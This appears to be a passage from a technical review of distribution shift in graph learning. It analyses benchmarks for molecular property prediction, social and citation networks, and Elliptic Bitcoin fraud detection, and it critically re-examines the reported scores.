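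Comparing the split with an ordinary scaffold split could mislead if they had different proportions or treated molecules without rings differently. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a matched control with the same groups and the same 70/10/20 division, but without selecting groups by their score. The table compares the two splits for a small neural network that takes fingerprints as input. It also includes Lo-Hi and DataSAIL, a program that searches for divisions with little similarity between the two sides. Dashes mark cases where these methods found no usable division. In the last two rows, lower is better.

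| Property and measure | Matched scaffold | Frontier | Lo-Hi | DataSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-brain-barrier permeability, ROC-AUC | 0.879 | 0.409 | 0.695 | 0.618 |
| Absorption in the intestine, ROC-AUC | 0.717 | 0.538 | 0.691 | 0.412 |
| Inhibition of the enzyme CYP2D6, precision–recall area | 0.569 | 0.383 | 0.262 | – |
| Liver injury, ROC-AUC | 0.811 | 0.584 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Binding to plasma proteins, error | 11.2 | 17.9 | – | 10.4 |
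| Solubility, error | 1.37 | 1.92 | 1.54 | – |

The network did worse on the frontier for all six properties. Zheng and colleagues put the median increase in error at 87%, using 1 minus the score as the error in the first four rows. If we calculate the increases from the averages in the table instead, the median is 61%. The difference probably comes from runs in which the control's error was very small, which makes the ratio very large. The control scores for intestinal absorption varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.16 over five runs.

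The permeability result is the most striking because its ROC-AUC of 0.409 is worse than guessing. The network tended to rank molecules that can't enter the brain above those that can. A change in class proportions alone can't produce this, since ROC-AUC doesn't depend on them.

To find the source of the reversal, Zheng and colleagues sorted the test molecules into five groups by frontier score. From the least to the most remote group, the share of permeable molecules fell from 65% to 14%, while the network's average predicted probability rose from 0.71 to 0.91. An impermeable molecule was therefore more likely than a permeable one to come from a remote group, where the predictions were higher. Within the groups, the network still ranked molecules slightly better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.563.

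It isn't clear why the predictions rose. One possibility, which Zheng and colleagues don't test, is that most substructures raised the predicted score because 86% of the training molecules were permeable. A molecule could then score high just because it has many substructures, much as a sum readout grows with the size of a graph.

This failure did not show up in validation, where the simpler network had a ROC-AUC of 0.805 on the groups just short of the frontier. A message-passing network didn't reverse the ranking, but its ROC-AUC still fell from 0.888 on the control to 0.659 on the frontier. The reversal therefore seems specific to the simpler network, although both networks lost accuracy.

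No split was the hardest for every property. DataSAIL was harder than the frontier for intestinal absorption and slightly easier than the control for plasma binding. This is understandable because the methods define distance differently, and a molecule made of familiar pieces can still be unusually large or polar. When Zheng and colleagues ranked the frontier molecules by novelty, the rankings based on fingerprints and on physical and chemical properties had an average correlation of only 0.198.

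The frontier is a stress test and doesn't simulate any project's history. It probably overstates the loss for a company whose new compounds resemble its old ones, but it may be more accurate for a team that screens natural products. In CMNPD, a database of 31,561 marine compounds, 80.3% were farther out in physical and chemical properties than any molecule in the training set for plasma binding.

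BOOM, a benchmark from 2025, instead selects test molecules with extreme property values. This corresponds to the search for a compound better than any known one. Some models can't make the predictions this requires. A random forest, for instance, predicts an average of training labels, so it can't predict a value above the highest one in its training set.

### When the measurement changes

Chemists often report potency as the IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves the activity of its target. For an inhibitor that competes with the enzyme's natural substrate, a standard formula gives

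IC50 = Kᵢ (1 + S/Kₘ),

where Kᵢ measures how tightly the compound binds, S is the concentration of the substrate in the assay, and Kₘ is a constant of the enzyme. Suppose Kᵢ is 0.1 micromolar. A laboratory that sets S equal to Kₘ will measure an IC50 of 0.2 micromolar, and one that sets S to 19 times Kₘ will measure 2 micromolar. With a threshold of 1 micromolar, the same molecule is active in one dataset and inactive in the other.

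This is concept shift, because P(Y | G) changes while the molecules stay the same. It is a mild case, since every competitive inhibitor's IC50 rises by the same factor of ten. The compounds' ranking doesn't change, and a few compounds measured in both laboratories would be enough to estimate the correction. A switch from isolated enzymes to living cells is harder to correct for, because a compound's effect then also depends on whether it gets into the cell.

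DrugOOD, a benchmark from 2022, includes splits of this kind. It draws on ChEMBL, a public database of published measurements, and treats each assay as an environment, so the test assays never occur in training. It also has datasets with different levels of measurement noise, and splits by scaffold, molecule size and target protein. But a new assay usually comes with new molecules, since each research group publishes its own series. A lower score on an assay split can therefore reflect unfamiliar molecules, different labels or both. To separate the two effects, researchers need molecules that were measured in both a training assay and a test assay.

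Screening campaigns provide such molecules because they test promising compounds again. The first screen uses a loose threshold to miss few active compounds, so it lets many false positives through. For one of the datasets in WelQrate, Liu and colleagues started with a screen of 63,676 compounds against a receptor in the brain, which found 1,665 active ones. They then used a second screen to confirm the activity and another to exclude compounds that also acted on an unwanted target. The final dataset has 164 active compounds. Chemical filters, which removed about 5% of all compounds, explain some of the loss, but most of it probably comes from the follow-up screens.

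If so, a model that predicted the first screen's results perfectly would be wrong about most of the compounds it predicted to be active. Splitting the first screen into training and test sets wouldn't reveal this, however different the molecules in the two sets were, because the labels in both would come from the same unreliable screen.

Noise also limits accuracy. Suppose a compound's true potency is 0.2 log units above the threshold, and measurements have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. About one measurement in four will then fall below the threshold, and the compound will be labelled inactive. If the training assay has smaller errors than the test assay, a model will seem to get worse even if its estimates of true potency are equally good.

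Some labels are predictions rather than measurements. Zheng and colleagues point out that the six ADMET properties listed in CMNPD come from commercial software. A model trained on them would learn to imitate the software, and its score would measure only how well it did so. When Zheng and colleagues compared their own models' solubility predictions with the software's, the average difference grew from 1.16 log units for the most familiar fifth of the molecules to 5.43 for the least familiar. For CYP2D6, agreement was better for less familiar molecules. Without experiments, neither result shows which of the two predictors was right.

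### Near-identical molecules with different activity

The splits by cluster, neighbour and frontier are all based on the assumption that a model is more reliable close to its training data. This is true on average, but not for activity cliffs, which are pairs of molecules with similar structures but very different activity. If one molecule of such a pair is in the training data, the prediction for the other will be wrongly treated as safe, because the distance between them depends only on their structures.

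Guo and colleagues acknowledge these cases but argue that similar molecules usually have similar properties. Their example is vorinostat and pyroxamide, which have different scaffolds but are otherwise much alike. They compare the two compounds' pIC50, the negative logarithm of the IC50. A difference of one unit means a tenfold difference in potency.

| Target | Vorinostat | Pyroxamide | Ratio of potencies |
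|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC6 (enzyme) | 7.43 | 7.70 | 1.9 |
| HDAC1 (enzyme) | 6.74 | 5.85 | 7.8 |
| HCT-116 (cancer cells) | 5.80 | 5.19 | 4.1 |

Guo and colleagues present the correlation of 0.938 between the two compounds as a sign of their similarity. But with only three targets, unrelated values would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 23% of the time. On HDAC1, vorinostat is nearly eight times as potent as pyroxamide. By the one-micromolar threshold that Guo and colleagues use for cell growth, vorinostat would count as active and pyroxamide as inactive. The pair therefore shows both why scaffold splits can be too easy and why a close relative in the training set doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

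Graph neural networks have particular difficulty with activity cliffs. In a two-layer network, replacing one atom changes the representations only of atoms within two bonds. If that is 8 atoms out of 30, the other 22 contribute the same amount as before to a sum or mean readout. To predict the cliff, the network has to respond very strongly to a small local change, although training on mostly similar pairs with similar activity makes it respond weakly.

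Activity cliffs can occur without a distribution shift, but the type of split changes how they affect the score. With a random split, one molecule of a pair may be in the training set and the other in the test set, and the model is then likely to predict the training molecule's activity for both. A cluster split usually puts both molecules on the same side. If they are in the test set, the model will probably predict similar activities for them and be wrong about at least one. A low average error on the test set can hide such mistakes, so a team in lead optimisation should also check how often the model correctly ranks pairs of similar molecules.

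Some apparent cliffs are errors in the data. Reimer and colleagues found 124 duplicate entries in BBBP, and 74 of them had conflicting labels. The distance between duplicates is zero, so no model that uses only molecular structure could get both conflicting labels right. If two nearly identical molecules have very different labels in a dataset compiled from many sources, the surest way to check whether the difference is real is to measure both again in the same assay.

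## Social and citation networks from different places and times

People in different places choose friends and cite papers differently, whereas molecules follow the same chemistry everywhere. Two networks that record the same kind of relation can differ in their features, connections and class proportions at the same time. Networks also change over time, and old nodes keep gaining edges after a model has trained on them.

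### Twitch users who speak other languages

On the streaming site Twitch, people broadcast themselves, mostly playing video games. In GOOD's version of the data, the nodes are users, their features are games, and edges link friends. The task is to predict whether a user streams mature content. Gui and colleagues reported in 2022 that ordinary training (ERM) achieved a ROC-AUC of 70.66% on users who spoke the training languages but 48.95%, no better than chance, on users who spoke other languages.

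The games are a more likely cause of this than a change in the share of mature streamers, which isn't enough of an explanation because ROC-AUC doesn't depend on class proportions. If few people in the training languages play a certain game, training barely adjusts the weights for it, as with the unfamiliar word in the section on feature shift.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning*, treated each region as a separate network. The German network is the largest, with 9,498 users and 153,138 friendships, and the Portuguese network is the smallest, with 1,912 users and 31,299 friendships. The average user has about 32 friends in the German network and 33 in the Portuguese one, so the two differ greatly in size but very little in average number of neighbours.

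They used standard training to fit three kinds of graph neural network to the German users, then tested them on five other regions. The table gives the ROC-AUC in per cent.

| Network | Spanish | French | Portuguese | Russian | Taiwan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 54.6 | 52.3 | 49.9 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| GAT | 62.3 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 55.0 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| GCNII | 63.2 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 59.4 |

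The GCN averages over a user's friends. GAT learns how much weight to give each friend, and GCNII feeds the user's initial representation back in at every layer. Both can limit how much friends contribute, and both scored at least 7 points higher on average than the GCN. Gui and colleagues also used a GCN, so their result is probably due partly to the choice of network and partly to the change of language. GAT and GCNII still scored low, but without a score for held-out German users, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the shift.

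In GOOD's concept split, the link between language and label changes. The network scored 80.29% on in-distribution users, compared with 68.05% on a random split, because language had become a useful clue to the label. It scored 57.32% on the shifted users, and this fell to 48.57% when Gui and colleagues chose the final version of the network using only in-distribution data.

### Facebook friendships at different universities

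Facebook-100 contains friendship networks from 100 American universities, all from 2005. Hao and colleagues trained a GCN on three universities at a time to predict each user's gender. With ordinary training, its accuracy was about 51% at Penn State and between 51% and 57% at Brown, depending on which universities it had learned from.

The university networks differ widely in size. Caltech, one of the training networks, has 769 users and 16,656 friendships, or about 43 friends per user. Penn State has 41,536 users, and because no network in the experiments has more than 1,590,655 friendships, its users have at most 77 friends on average. Penn State therefore has 54 times as many users as Caltech but less than twice as many friends per user. If it were as dense as Caltech, its average user would have more than 2,300 friends.

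Mao and colleagues measured a homophily gap, which shows that connections between classes also change. Han and colleagues found that neighbourhoods differ more than features. These findings suggest that Facebook-100 mainly tests structural shift, whereas new games probably matter more on Twitch.

It is less clear how much the shift reduces accuracy. Friends and profile details may be poor predictors of a person's gender even within one university, in which case a score of 51% reflects the difficulty of the task more than the change of university. Ordinary training and EERM, a method designed to withstand shifts, also have exactly the same mean and standard deviation at Brown in one setting (56.82% ± 0.26 over ten runs). Two separately trained sets of networks are unlikely to match so closely unless they predicted the same gender for almost everyone or one table entry repeats the other by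 mistake.

### Web pages from a few universities

In GOOD-WebKB, the nodes are pages from university websites, the features are the words on each page and the edges are hyperlinks. The task is to sort the pages into five kinds. In 2022, ordinary training reached 38.25% accuracy on universities in the training data and 14.29% on a new one, below the 20% expected from guessing.

The split has 244 training pages, 61 in-distribution test pages and 126 out-of-distribution test pages, so 14.29% corresponds to about 18 correct answers. If we treat the pages as independent, the margins of error are about 12 percentage points for the in-distribution score and 6 for the out-of-distribution score. The drop is too large to be noise alone, but these samples are too small to measure it precisely. A network that assigns nearly every page to the most common class in its training data can score below 20%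 if that class is rare at the new university, so such a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the words or links have reversed their meaning.

The score on familiar universities is low because the pages often link to pages of other kinds, which makes averaging over neighbours a poor choice even without a shift. Xu and colleagues tested their 2026 uncertainty model on each university separately, and it reached 85.1% on Cornell, 91.3% on Texas and 93.3% on Wisconsin. A version whose main component was a GCN, which averages over neighbours, reached only 45.6% on Texas.

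Even with a better architecture, accuracy still fell under new conditions. The model that scored at least 85% within each university scored 36.4% on GOOD's concept split. The GCN version scored 40.8% there, compared with 27.2% for a GCN with ordinary training. That difference is about 15 of the 109 test pages.

### Citation networks from six countries

The Microsoft Academic Graph (MAG), a large database of scientific papers, allows a comparison with far more nodes. In 2024, Liu and colleagues built a separate citation network for each of the six countries with the most papers. Together the networks contain about 377,000 papers and 1.35 million citations. The task is to predict the venue where a paper was published, with one class for each of 19 common venues and another for all the rest.

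They measured two differences between countries on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference in venues is the share of papers that would have to move to another venue for the two countries to have the same mix of venues. The difference in links is the same kind of share, calculated for the venues of papers that cite or are cited by papers from a given venue. It is averaged over venues, with more weight on those with more links. Unlike the CSS score from the section on structural shift, it doesn't depend on the number of links, only on where they go.

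The table gives both measures and the accuracy of ordinary training, for networks trained on American and on Chinese papers.

| Tested on | Links (US) | Venues (US) | Accuracy (US) | Links (China) | Venues (China) | Accuracy (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.14 | 0.17 | 37.6% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 22.2% |
| China | 0.19 | 0.27 | 26.9% | – | – | – |
| United States | – | – | – | 0.19 | 0.27 | 31.5% |
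| Germany | 0.23 | 0.15 | 26.4% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 13.3% |
| France | 0.27 | 0.17 | 20.1% | 0.21 | 0.23 | 10.9% |
| Russia | 0.32 | 0.39 | 21.7% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 10.9% |

Accuracy tends to be lower where the links differ more from those in the training country, with a rank correlation of −0.9 for each training country. The correlation between accuracy and the difference in venues is −0.3 with American training data and +0.4 with Chinese, so the mix of venues predicts accuracy poorly. There are only five test countries, but correcting for the links also helped much more on these graphs than correcting for the venues.

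The links can't be the whole explanation. Japan is about equally far from both training countries by either measure, yet the network trained on American papers was 15 points more accurate on Japanese papers. Features might account for this if the words in Japanese papers are more like those in American papers than those in the other training country's papers, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure how features differ. The amount of training data may also matter. The table shows which countries are harder, but it doesn't give the American network's accuracy on American papers held out from training, so the accuracy lost by moving to another country can't be calculated.

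These scores are also somewhat favourable to the networks, because Liu and colleagues chose the final version of each network using 20% of the labels in the test country. A team applying a model to a new country might not have those labels.

### What changes in a citation network over time

Computer science has grown so quickly that 78,402 of the 169,343 computer science papers in the Arxiv dataset, or 46%, are from 2018 to 2020. The new papers are spread across the 40 subject areas in different proportions from the older ones, which is label shift. The features shift too, because subjects acquire new vocabulary and old words acquire new meanings. In 2010 a paper about transformers was probably about electrical equipment, but since 2017 the word has usually meant a type of neural network. Authors also change whom they cite. When researchers in many fields adopt machine learning, they start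 to cite machine learning papers, even if their own subject stays the same.

Liu and colleagues measured the changes in subjects and links for several training and test periods, using the same two measures as for the countries.

| Trained on papers up to | Tested on papers from | Links | Subjects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2014–2016 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 37.9% |
| 2007 | 2016–2018 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 35.2% |
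| 2009 | 2014–2016 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 43.5% |
| 2009 | 2016–2018 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 40.2% |
| 2011 | 2014–2016 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 51.8% |
| 2011 | 2016–2018 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 52.6% |

Extending the training period from 2007 to 2011 raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points. The subject mix in the training papers still differed just as much from that in the test papers, so a closer mix can't explain the gain. The links became more similar, but the later training sets also contain more papers, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

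Keeping the same training papers and moving the test period two years later comes closer to isolating the effect of time. Accuracy then fell by about 3 points for models trained on papers up to 2007 or 2009, and rose slightly for those trained on papers up to 2011. In all three cases, the difference in subject proportions between training and test papers grew by about half. This dataset therefore gives little evidence that changes in subject proportions cause most of the loss in accuracy.

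### Short and long gaps between training and test

On the covariate split of GOOD-Arxiv by year, Gui and colleagues found an accuracy of 72.69% in distribution and 71.08% out of distribution, a loss of 1.6 points. This split trains on papers up to 2017 and tests on papers from 2019 and 2020, so the time gap is short. Hao and colleagues trained GraphSAGE, another network that averages over neighbours, on papers up to 2011. Its accuracy was 42.6% on papers from 2014–2016, 40.5% on 2016–2018 and 37.2% on 2018–2020. For papers from around 2019, accuracy was about 34 points lower with the training set that ends in 2011 than with the one that ends in 2017.

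Not all of that comes from the age of the training data. The set that ends in 2017 is much larger and covers the years in which deep learning spread through computer science. GOOD also marks the nodes of one complete graph as training or test nodes, so the model can use later papers and their citations during training, though not their labels. Liu and colleagues end the training graph at the last year of the training period, which is closer to the data a team would have had at the time.

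Accuracy also depends on the details of the experiment. Liu and colleagues also trained GraphSAGE on papers up to 2011, but their accuracy was 9 and 12 points higher than Hao and colleagues' on the two test periods the studies share. One difference is that Liu and colleagues chose the final model using labels from the test period, whereas Hao and colleagues used papers from between 2011 and 2014. A model that looks adequate on papers from 2013 may not be the best one for papers from 2017.

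Later papers aren't always harder to classify, either. Hao and colleagues also tried a method that averages each paper's representation with those of its neighbours and picks the subject with the most similar average representation. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% on the earliest test period to 56.7% on the latest. The papers from 2018–2020 must therefore contain enough familiar evidence for a model with labels only up to 2011 to exceed 37.2% accuracy.

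The May 2026 safety study by Guo and colleagues uses an even wider gap, training on papers up to 2010 and testing on papers from 2017 onwards. This makes the shift severe, but it suits a different question from GOOD's split. A company that retrains its model every year would learn more from a gap of one or two years, while the wider gap is relevant to an archive that labelled its papers once and never revisited them.

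All of these splits concern new papers. GOOD's concept split by year instead changes the link between year and subject, and scores fell further on it, from 74.76% to 67.32%. Newer methods have done little to reduce this drop. In the 2026 comparison by Xu and colleagues, ordinary training scored 65.64% and the best method scored 66.76%.

### How an old paper changes after training

A paper's reference list is fixed at publication, but other papers can go on citing that paper for decades. Most graph models treat a citation as an edge in both directions, so each new citation gives the old paper another neighbour.

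In an invented example, a 2008 paper on numerical analysis has 12 neighbours at the end of 2011, nine in numerical analysis and three in machine learning. One feature is +1 for papers in numerical analysis and −1 for those in machine learning, so the neighbours' average is (9 − 3)/12 = 0.5. By 2018 the paper has gained 30 citations, 27 of them from machine learning. It now has 12 neighbours in numerical analysis and 30 in machine learning, and the average is (12 − 30)/42, or about −0.43.

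The paper's text and subject have not changed, but a graph neural network that relies on the neighbours' average would now place it in machine learning. A sum would change even more, from 6 to −18. The error can also spread, because in a two-layer network a new paper that cites the old one also receives information about the old paper's other neighbours.

On the day a paper appears, all its edges come from its own reference list, whereas a training paper published ten years earlier may have mostly incoming citations. Papers of different ages therefore differ in the number and kind of their neighbours, even if citation habits never change.

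An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the kind of neighbours a node has matters more than the number, at least for graph neural networks that average over neighbours. They generated graphs with three classes in which the average training node had about 60 neighbours, two thirds of them in its own class. When test nodes had only 15 neighbours in the same proportions, accuracy was still 96.2%. When they had 60 neighbours but only a third were in their own class, accuracy fell to 57.0%. With three equal classes, a third is the share expected by chance, so the neighbours no longer carried any information about the label. For an old paper in a citation network, citations from other fields are therefore likely to reduce accuracy more than additional citations from its own field.

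Social networks also change over time. A person who joins a site at 18 may have mostly school friends at first and mostly colleagues ten years later. A team can keep the representation it first computed for that person, which becomes outdated, or recompute it from the current network, which the trained weights may not suit. Training on snapshots from several dates would at least give the model examples of the same node with different neighbours.

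### Bots and the rules of the platform

Bots are accounts run by programs, and the people behind them try to avoid detection, a difficulty that citation networks mostly lack. If a detector identifies bots by looking for accounts that follow one another, their operators can make them follow ordinary users instead. If this works, it could move the network towards the situation in the voting example from the section on structural shift, where nearly every prediction was wrong once most neighbours belonged to the other class. Real detectors, however, also use an account's posts and profile.

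The platform can also cause concept shift. Twitter's blue badge used to mark accounts whose identity its staff had checked, but in November 2022 the company began selling it to subscribers. A detector trained on older data might have learned that accounts with a badge are almost never bots. The feature still has the same two values, but a bot's operator can now buy the badge.

Moving a detector to another platform changes what the edges mean, even if both networks are converted to the same kind of adjacency matrix. A bot can follow thousands of people on Twitter within a short time because following doesn't require their consent, but it can't gain thousands of Facebook friends unless they accept. A high number of neighbours would therefore be weak evidence of popularity on Twitter and stronger evidence on Facebook.

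### Differences that come from collecting the data

Differences between two samples of the same network can look like a distribution shift even when nothing about the people has changed. If researchers keep a random fifth of all accounts, a user who had ten friends has two left on average. In the voting example, the same loss of neighbours cut accuracy from 98% to 80%, so sampling alone could make a good detector look much worse.

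Collecting accounts by following friendships oversamples well-connected users. Suppose half of all users have 2 friends and the other half have 20. Picking a user at random selects one with 20 friends half the time. Picking a friendship at random, and then one of the two users in it, selects one with 20 friends 20 times out of 22, or 91% of the time. A neural network trained on such a sample gets few examples of users with only 2 friends, although they make up half of the site.

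Deleted accounts distort comparisons between periods. If a platform has 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them bots, and removes 800 of the bots before a second team collects its data, the share of bots falls from 10% to about 2%. The remaining 200 are those the platform's detector missed. Part of any drop in accuracy would then come from moderation, even if the surviving bots behave as before.

The relations researchers can record also depend on their access to data. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, which made complete follower lists expensive to collect. A network built from visible replies instead will have different connections, because people often follow accounts they never answer and argue with accounts they don't follow.

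Citation data have the same weakness. To build the country networks, Liu and colleagues kept a citation only if both papers came from the same country, and dropped papers with no such citation. If an American paper and a Russian paper each had 20 citation links, 12 of them domestic for the American paper and 2 for the Russian one, the American paper would keep six times as many links. Some of the measured distance between countries may therefore reflect how much each country cites work from abroad. The distance also depends on how papers are assigned to countries. Liu and colleagues used the corresponding author's institution where they could find it and otherwise took a majority vote among all the authors' institutions.

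Comparing citation networks from the ACM and DBLP databases suggests how much the choice of database can matter. Both cover computer science, and the task is to predict a paper's research topic. By the 2024 measures, the networks differ by 0.34 in their class mix and 0.18 in their links. Models trained in the ordinary way on one network and tested on the other scored 57.3% in one direction and 47.8% in the other. The difference in links is moderate, about the same as that between the United States and China networks, which suggests that the extreme CSS score the two databases received in 2023 came mostly from a few pairs of topics with hardly any links between them.

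Researchers can directly check whether an apparent shift comes from a change in collection method by collecting one network in two ways at the same time. If follower lists and replies from the same week differ as much as the data from two different years, the change of method could account for the whole shift. If this check is no longer possible, researchers can at least compare only the accounts or papers that appear in both collections. This removes differences in which accounts or papers were included, but not differences in which of their links the collectors could see.

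## Transaction networks when markets and crime change

Payment networks can change faster than friendship or citation networks. A jump in the price of bitcoin alters the amounts people send, and a police raid can end thousands of illegal trades at once. Criminals also try to avoid detection, and investigators may need months to find out which payments were illegal. Most of the evidence on how graph models perform under these changes comes from one sample of Bitcoin transactions, which spans the closure of an illegal online market.

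### The Elliptic data

*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Its nodes are 203,769 transactions, and each of its 234,355 edges links a transaction to a later one that spends its bitcoins. Elliptic labelled 4,545 transactions illicit because the sender was, for example, a scam, a ransomware operation or a Ponzi scheme. It labelled 42,019 licit because the sender was, for example, an exchange or a miner. The other 77% have no label.

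The transactions fall into 49 periods about two weeks apart. Each period contains transactions that appeared within three hours of one another, and no edge connects transactions from different periods. Weber and colleagues trained on periods 1 to 34 and tested on periods 35 to 49.

Other researchers have since matched the anonymous transactions to the public Bitcoin ledger. *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* (Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues, 2026) dates the snapshots from 1 January 2016 to 2 October 2017. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) dates the end of the training periods to 18 March 2017.

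Weber and colleagues report that a dark market, a hidden website for illegal trade, suddenly closed at period 43. A formula by Alexander, a data scientist at the blockchain analysis company Clain, dates period 42 to about 2 July 2017 and period 43 to about 15 July. Weber and colleagues don't name the market, but AlphaBay, then the largest dark market, is the obvious candidate because it went offline between those dates.

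### Random forests were ahead from the start

Since 93.5% of the labelled test transactions are licit, a model can reach 93.5% accuracy by flagging nothing. Researchers therefore report F1 for the illicit class, which combines precision (the share of flagged transactions that are illicit) with recall (the share of illicit transactions that the model flags). The table compares the 2019 scores with those in Maganti's *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026).

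| Model | Passes messages along edges | F1, Weber and colleagues | F1, Maganti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | no | 0.481 | 0.53 |
| MLP | no | 0.653 | 0.549 |
| Random forest | no | 0.788 | 0.821 |
| GCN | yes | 0.628 | 0.503 |
| GCN with a direct path for a node's own features | yes | 0.705 | – |
| EvolveGCN (weights change over time) | yes | 0.720 | – |
| GAT | yes | – | 0.610 |
| GraphSAGE | yes | – | 0.689 |

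In 2019, Weber and colleagues reported a score of 0.788 for the random forest, higher than for any of their graph networks. Maganti gives this score as 0.64 and presents the forest's lead as a reversal of the accepted ranking, but the new result confirms the 2019 ranking.

The forest still gets some information from the graph, because 72 of each transaction's 166 features summarise its neighbours' features, much as one round of message passing would. Without these 72, the forest scored 0.694 in 2019, slightly below the better GCN.

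Adding a graph network's representations to a random forest's inputs raised its F1 from 0.788 to 0.796 in the 2019 study, but lowered it from 0.823 to 0.699 in Maganti's experiment.

All these scores pool the 15 test periods, which hides the effect of the closure. By Maganti's counts, about three quarters of the illicit test transactions come from periods 35 to 42, so a model could catch all of those, miss every later one and still have a recall of about 0.76. Weber and colleagues plotted F1 for each period, and every method did poorly after the closure. Even a forest that they retrained after each test period, using the true labels, couldn't reliably find the new illicit transactions.

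### Does a smaller share of fraud explain the collapse?

Maganti attributes the collapse to label shift. Illicit transactions made up 11.6% of the labelled transactions in the training periods and 11.1% in period 42, but only 1.8% in period 43 and 0.3% in period 46.

We can test this by calculating what label shift alone would do. Suppose a model flags 70% of illicit transactions and 2% of licit ones. These rates are close to the overall ones for Maganti's best GraphSAGE network, which flagged 67% and about 1.9%. If π is the illicit share, precision is

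0.70 π / (0.70 π + 0.02 (1 − π)).

When the illicit share π falls from 11.6% to 0.3%, precision drops from 0.82 to 0.10 because false alarms now outnumber the few illicit transactions. Recall stays at 0.70 because it depends only on the illicit transactions. Under pure label shift, these look the same as before, so a fixed model flags the same share of them however many there are.

The next table compares this prediction with Maganti's results for a GraphSAGE network that gives extra weight to illicit examples in training.

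| Period | Illicit share | Predicted recall | Predicted F1 | Reported recall | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.834 | 0.784 |
| 42 | 11.1% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.360 | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.016 |
| 46 | 0.3% | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 49 | 11.8% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.040 | 0.027 |

Label shift can't explain the collapse in reported recall. In period 49, the clearest case, the illicit share was back at 11.8%, slightly above the training average, but the network detected only 4% of the illicit transactions. Recall had also fallen by more than half between periods 35 and 42, before the market closed and with the illicit share only slightly lower.

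Maganti also found that the threshold giving the highest F1 fell from 0.72 in periods 35–42 to 0.40 in periods 43–49. If illicit transactions had become rarer and nothing else had changed, the threshold should have risen, because flagging a transaction would have required stronger evidence.

No choice of threshold would have made this network perform well in the later periods. Its average precision was 0.031, no better than a random ranking, which would score about 0.037, the average illicit share.

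Maganti's main evidence for label shift is that the distance between the features of the training transactions and those of each test period stayed roughly constant, between 0.20 and 0.31. But this distance is calculated over all transactions together, and about 96% of the labelled ones were licit after the closure, so it might have barely changed even if every illicit transaction had looked different. Han and colleagues compared each class separately and did find growing differences in Elliptic.

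The per-period figures need some caution. They seem to come from a weaker network than the one that scored 0.689, because recall is too low, even in the early periods, to give an overall recall of 0.67. The recall of 0.013 in period 46 is impossible with three illicit transactions and ten training runs, since the smallest average above zero would be 1/30, or 0.033. Maganti's counts per period also add up to 14,650 labelled transactions instead of 16,670. But the collapse isn't in doubt, because it also appears in Maganti's graph of the stronger network and in the 2019 results.

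### A different mix of crimes

A change in the mix of crimes could reduce both the illicit share of transactions and a model's recall. Suppose a period has 1,000 labelled transactions, of which 100 are dark-market trades and 10 are other crimes. A model detects 75 of the trades but only one of the other crimes, so its recall is 76/110, or 69%. If the market then closes and its trades disappear, the illicit share falls from 11% to about 1% and recall falls to 10%, even though the remaining crimes look the same as before.

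In this example, the proportions change within the illicit class. That alters P(X | Y), so it isn't label shift for the two labels the model predicts. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025) likewise attributes the failure at period 43 to a sudden change in the features of illicit cases.

The explanation also fits the failure of the retrained forest, since periods 43 to 46 contain only a few dozen labelled illicit transactions, which are very few examples for learning a new type of crime. It fits period 49 too, if the illicit transactions that had appeared by then differed in kind from those in the training data. We can't confirm the explanation, because the released labels record only whether a transaction was illicit, not which crime it involved. It is also uncertain because 77% of transactions have no label. If buyers moved to a new market that Elliptic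 hadn't yet identified, their trades would be missing from the illicit class.

Licit transactions also seem to have changed, so a change in the mix of crimes doesn't explain everything. The reported precision and recall imply that the network flagged about 5% of licit transactions in period 35 and 26% in period 49, when it flagged licit transactions more often than illicit ones. This looks like concept shift, although the problems with the per-period figures make it hard to be sure.

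The neighbourhoods of illicit transactions probably changed as well. Suppose an illicit transaction is ten times as likely to link to any given illicit transaction as to any given licit one. About 56% of its neighbours are illicit when the illicit share is 11.1%, but only 15% are when the share is 1.8%. A network that averages over neighbours would therefore combine mostly licit features around an illicit transaction, even though the preference for illicit partners hadn't changed. This may have worsened the results in period 43, but it doesn't explain period 49, when the share had recovered. It also can't be the main cause, since models without message passing failed too.

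Period 36 would make a good test because its illicit share was only 1.9% but the market was still open. If recall was high in that period and low in period 43, the number of illicit transactions can't have been the problem.

### Test-period data and shuffled edges

Maganti trained one GraphSAGE network inductively, on the graph of periods 1 to 34, and another transductively, on the whole graph but with labels from only those periods. The inductive network reached an F1 of 0.689 and the transductive one 0.294. Maganti concludes that edges between training and test periods introduced misleading information during training.

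But Elliptic has no such edges, as Maganti acknowledges elsewhere in the same paper, so no message could pass from a test transaction to a labelled one during transductive training. Test transactions could still influence training through batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using their average and spread over all the nodes present, including the test nodes.

The two networks also differ greatly in how readily they flag a transaction. The transductive one had a recall of about 0.76 but a precision of only 0.18, so it flagged roughly 24% of licit transactions. Its ROC-AUC was 0.846, against 0.928 for the inductive network, a much smaller gap than the one between their F1 scores. A better threshold might have closed part of the F1 gap. Repeating the experiment without batch normalisation would show how much of the rest comes from batch normalisation.

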